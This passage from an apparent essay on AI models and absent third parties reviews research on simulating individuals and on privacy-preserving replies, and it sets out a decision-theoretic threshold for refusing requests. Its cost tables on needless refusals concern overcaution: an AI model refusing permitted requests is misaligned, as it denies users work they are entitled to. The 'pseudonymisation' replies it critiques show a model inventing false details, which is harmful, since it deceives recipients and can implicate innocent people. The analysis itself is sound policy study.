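The most discouraging result for an assistant comes from the short paragraphs in which participants described their own background and personality. With these, the model did no better than if it had given everyone the most common answer. A user's sketch of her brother would usually be shorter and second-hand. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the user, because the participants wrote their paragraphs without knowing what the model would have to predict, whereas her remark about family dinners is directly about the arrest story.

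A full two-hour interview may be unnecessary. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. What remained averaged about 1,300 words, which a long thread of text messages can easily contain. But the interviewer had asked people to tell the story of their lives, and most texts are about everyday arrangements.

The simulations did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. Participants played five economic games, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The average for all participants predicted their choices at least as accurately as any version of the simulation, and the interviews did not help. The researchers suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they behave when something is at stake. Tom might tell an interviewer that he can laugh at himself and still be furious when his new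 father-in-law hears about the arrest.

Models also tend to replace individuals with a generic person. When Claude had only demographic facts about someone, its answers matched those of a simulated generic person 75% of the time and those of the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the generic person 64% of the time and the real person 73%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of how well models predict people's personality scores, reports that many of the set-ups it tested gave predictions close to what a model would predict for anyone, and warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. A model that treats everyone as typical is seldom far wrong on average, but it will fail to predict an objection that most people would not share.

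More data about the person doesn't always solve this. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which uses 500 survey answers from each of more than two thousand people, cites evidence that extra personal context is not enough by itself. It cites research by Peng and colleagues in which simulations built from those answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's responses across 164 outcomes, as reported in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). A correlation of 0 would mean that the simulations did not track differences between people at all, and 1 that they tracked them perfectly.

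### Predicting people from what they have written

None of those studies examined what a particular person would object to. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *PrivacyReasoner*. They collected comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and tried to predict how individual users would react to stories about privacy, such as Apple's plan to scan phones for images of child abuse.

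Their system first turns a user's past comments into short notes about their experiences, personality and outlook. When it gets a new story, it selects the relevant notes and writes a comment the user might have posted. A separate model then labels the generated comment and the real one with any of 14 concerns, such as data leaks or a lack of informed consent, and the researchers compare the labels.

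The system scored 0.473 on macro F1, a measure that penalises both missed concerns and wrongly predicted ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. A model given no information about the user scored 0.335. Using someone's past comments therefore improved the predictions, but the system still missed nearly half of the concerns people raised. Its score rose as the number of past comments increased from 25 to 500, and it scored about 0.4 in a separate test on users with little history.

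The system ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current one might do better. The task also differed from an assistant's. Everyone in the data had chosen to comment on the story, mostly to discuss what companies and governments do with data. Someone who writes angrily about Apple may not care whether a friend asks an AI to write a poem about him. An assistant could find hundreds of comments by a few prolific posters, but most absent people have left nothing comparable in public under their own names.

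Wellyanto's group used much more private material. They built a system to impersonate the study's lead author in text chats with his friends, using 434,085 messages from ten years of conversations, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. In ten rounds, a friend judged which of two players was the author, when one was the AI and the other was another friend pretending to be him. Friends picked the AI in seven. When the AI played against the author himself, friends identified him correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing.

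An AI can also sound like someone without knowing what they would mind. The system copied the author's slang and overused his emojis, but when one friend called it incompetent, it didn't react, and the friend remarked that the real author "would've pushed back". The model's instructions to stay on topic may have caused this, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now old. Still, an imitation that doesn't react to an insult is a poor guide to what its subject would object to.

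### Predicting what a patient would choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed a personalised predictor for incapacitated patients, which would need similar material, such as a patient's emails. The proposal's main supporters, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, acknowledged in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet finished and tested a prototype.

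They cite a related system from another group as an encouraging sign. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that this system, trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, reached 70.6% accuracy, about as good as relatives usually manage. It didn't use a language model, so the result doesn't show what one could learn from someone's emails. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested a language model, GPT-4, but on 50 synthetic patients that the researchers generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer.

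*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a more basic objection to these personalised predictors. If a patient's writings contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her doctors can read it themselves, in context. Without such evidence, the model will produce a plausible guess that has little to do with her. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor citing an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. The email would be more useful to his doctors than the prediction, but they might never have found it without the software.

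The objection applies even more clearly to Tom. If he once texted his sister "please never mention the arrest to Anna's parents", the assistant needs that message rather than a model of his personality. If he never said anything about it, ten years of his messages about football will not show whether he would object.

### Would the person object to the profile?

An assistant with access to the user's messages could search them for evidence, but the search might intrude more than the content. The divorcing friend might accept that the user pasted three of her messages into a chatbot to get help with a reply. She would have much better grounds to object if the assistant then read six years of their conversations and compiled notes on her temperament, even if only to find out what would upset her.

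Tu and colleagues built their profiles from public comments by anonymous accounts, and they warn that building similar profiles from other material could violate people's privacy. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the lead author's archive involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly agreed to its use. The team removed names, kept the raw messages on his device and destroyed the processed data afterwards. An assistant profiling one friend from a user's archive would likewise process what that friend wrote about her husband, children and boss.

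An assistant can't predict whether an absent person would object to being profiled without first profiling them, so developers have to decide for people in general whether to allow it. If assistants could profile anyone to predict their objections, anybody with a friend who uses AI might have a record of their sensitivities on a company's servers, which someone could use to hurt or manipulate them. In return, assistants would make slightly better guesses about what to leave out of, for example, a toast to them. People could reasonably reject a principle that allows this in favour of one that limits the assistant to what the user has supplied for the task.

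The narrower principle still lets the assistant notice a wish the friend has stated. If one of the pasted messages ends with "please keep this between us", the assistant should take that request into account, which it can do without inferring what sort of person she is or saving anything about her.

Profiling would also probably work worst for people who guard their privacy. They post little and text carefully, so a model would have less data about them. It would have to base its prediction on what most people would accept, even though these people are more likely than most to object.

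It would be better if people could state their own wishes. Earp and colleagues discuss letting patients approve or correct a model's predictions while they are still able to. For private messages, Wellyanto and colleagues propose that the messaging service, as well as the AI company, should handle consent. The service could notify the other person and let them refuse access to a particular conversation or withdraw it later. The divorcing friend could then keep her messages away from ChatGPT without anyone having to predict her answer. The user could still describe the divorce in their own words, and these controls would do little about old conversations with people who can no longer be reached.

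### A threshold for refusing

An assistant will usually have only a rough idea of how likely an objection is. Decision theory offers a rule for acting on that estimate. Let *q* be the probability that the absent person would reasonably object, *L* the loss if the assistant produces content she would reasonably object to, and *B* the loss if it refuses a request she would have had no reasonable objection to.

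Producing the content has an expected loss of *qL*, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*B*. The assistant should therefore produce the content when

*qL* < (1 − *q*)*B*.

Adding *qB* to both sides gives *q*(*B* + *L*) < *B*, and so

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a developer thinks unwelcome content is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, then *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, and the threshold is 1/10. The assistant should include the arrest in the toast only if the chance that Tom would reasonably object is below 10%. The threshold changes with the stakes. For a mild joke about his cooking, the two losses might be equal, making the threshold 1/2. For a card that could reveal that a colleague is gay, *L* might be 99, and even a 1% chance would be too high.

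The rule also shows whether an imperfect judge is worth having. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, and the absent person would reasonably object to 50 of them. Its judge, the part of the system that predicts objections, catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It therefore flags 40 requests correctly and 95 wrongly, and misses 10 objectionable ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for requests about absent people. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, the losses are as follows.

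| Policy | Unwelcome items produced | Needless refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 50 | 0 | 50 × 9 = 450 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 950 | 950 × 1 = 950 |
| Refuse what the judge flags | 10 | 95 | 10 × 9 + 95 × 1 = 185 |

Following the judge does by far the least harm overall, even though about 70% of its refusals are needless. A flagged request has a 40 in 135 chance (about 30%) of being objectionable, which is above the 10% threshold. A request that the judge passes has a 10 in 865 chance (about 1%).

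A more cautious judge can do worse overall. One that caught 90% of the objectionable requests but wrongly flagged 30% of the rest would miss only 5 and cause 285 needless refusals, for a weighted error total of 330.

The result also depends on how common objectionable requests are. If there were only 10 in 1,000, the original judge would catch 8, miss 2 and wrongly flag 99. Refusing everything it flagged would give a total loss of 117, compared with 90 for never refusing, so the assistant would do better to ignore the judge. With these values of *B* and *L*, the judge is worth following only if more than about 14 requests in 1,000 are objectionable. A developer might therefore use it for requests to mock someone but not for requests to summarise a meeting.

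The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. Among requests to which it assigns a 10% chance of objection, about one in ten should be requests that would draw an objection. This is hard to check because absent people rarely find out what the assistant wrote. Users who meet a needless refusal can complain or switch to a competitor, but a bride's parents who are upset by a toast don't report it to the AI company. A developer who relied on complaints would see most of the needless refusals but hardly any of the cases where an absent person objected, and would gradually make the assistant too permissive.

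The developer also chooses *L*, although the loss falls on people who aren't its customers. And the rule adds up different people's losses, which Scanlon's theory does not allow. A contractualist could still use a similar threshold by comparing one user's prospects with one absent person's.

### When the person has the final say

The threshold rule gives the wrong answer when the absent person has sovereignty over the matter. Suppose a user wants a sexual image of his girlfriend, and the assistant somehow knows there is only a 1% chance she would object. With a threshold of 10%, the rule allows the image. But she hasn't agreed to it, and a good prediction that she would agree is no substitute for her consent.

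If *L* were very large, the threshold would be close to zero and the assistant would refuse nearly every such request. Those refusals would be right, but for the wrong reason. If the assistant could be certain that the girlfriend would agree, *q* would be zero and the rule would allow the image however large *L* was, even though she had not made the decision herself.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose she has freely agreed to the image, but the assistant knows that women in her position usually object. A high *q* based on other women is then irrelevant, because she has made her decision. The assistant could estimate the probability that she has agreed, but that is a different number from *q*, and the user is again the only source of evidence. Developers should therefore separate out the content over which people have the final say, including realistic sexual images, before applying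 any threshold.

### Responses short of refusal

For the remaining requests, the AI usually has options besides writing exactly what the user wants and refusing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Daniel would reasonably object to the post about his return to work if it mentioned rehab. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, writing the post as requested has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Leaving out the rehab might make the post slightly less heartfelt, a loss of 0.2 to the user. If it also reduced the chance of an objection to 2%, the total expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.02 × 9 = 0.38, the lowest of the three.

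Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, tested several ways of editing a message in April 2026. They gave seven language models 792 scenarios in which someone asks the user a question and an honest answer would reveal a secret. For example, a user wants time off for a job interview and doesn't want her manager to know about it. The models replied in one of four ways:

- with no special protection
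- by *suppressing* the secret, which means leaving it out
- by *generalising* it, for instance to "a personal matter"
- by *pseudonymising* it, which here means inventing a plausible alternative, such as a training session.

A simulated recipient then asked two natural follow-up questions, and another model read the conversation and tried to guess the secret. Language models rated how useful the replies were and gave each conversation a leakage score of 1 for an exact guess, 0.5 for the right general category and 0 for neither. The researchers multiplied (1 − leakage) by the usefulness rating.

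Invention had the best combined score, at 0.764, followed by suppression at 0.730, no protection at 0.694 and generalisation at 0.664. Vague answers did badly because they sounded evasive and invited questions. The follow-up questions raised the rate of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points for generalisation, 8.3 for suppression and 3.9 for invention.

An absent person has reason to read these results differently, because the combined score gives a lot of weight to how useful the reply is, which matters mainly to the user and the recipient. Suppression had the lowest leakage for every model, averaging 0.16 across the seven, compared with 0.22 for invention, 0.24 for generalisation and 0.29 for no protection. If the main concern is protecting Daniel, the assistant should leave out the rehab entirely rather than call it "a difficult time".

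Inventing details creates a further problem when the secret belongs to someone else. Xiao and colleagues defend it as a way for users to control what others learn about them, and they restrict it to facts about the user, but their example concerns a colleague. A woman's partner messages her to ask about James Peterson, who is in trouble at her firm for leaking confidential information. In the pseudonymised reply, she tells him that he has mixed up the names and that a Michael Torres left a memo in a printer tray. This protects James by deceiving the partner, and if a Michael Torres works at the firm, it also falsely implicates him. An assistant can avoid both problems by writing "a colleague" or using an initial that readers will recognise as a placeholder.

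Removing a name protects someone only if readers can't work out who it is. That may be enough in a question to a stranger or a published essay, but it does little in an office of eight people, where everybody knows who has been away for six weeks. Similarly, in the scenarios involving partners and other intimates, generalising a secret that could lead to discrimination, such as a health condition, gave almost the same combined score as no protection at all. Someone who already knows about a partner's regular appointments can guess what "a health matter" means, and much of what users write about absent people goes to readers who know them.

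The assistant can also ask the user for facts that bear on whether Tom would object. It could ask whether the bride's parents know about the arrest, which she may not have thought to mention. This is more useful than asking whether Tom would mind, since she was going to say that he wouldn't anyway. A dishonest user can still lie, but a well-meaning one may realise that the story is a bad idea. A question is worth the interruption only if the answer could change what the assistant does. If Tom's chance of objecting is already 1%, or if the user has said that he begged her to keep quiet, there is nothing useful to ask.

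An assistant can avoid having to predict an objection by suggesting that the user ask the absent person. Tom's sister could text him to ask whether the arrest story is off limits, and the rest of the toast would still be a surprise. But the suggestion can be useless or dangerous when the two people are in conflict. An assistant should never tell a woman documenting her husband's violence to ask him first whether he minds.
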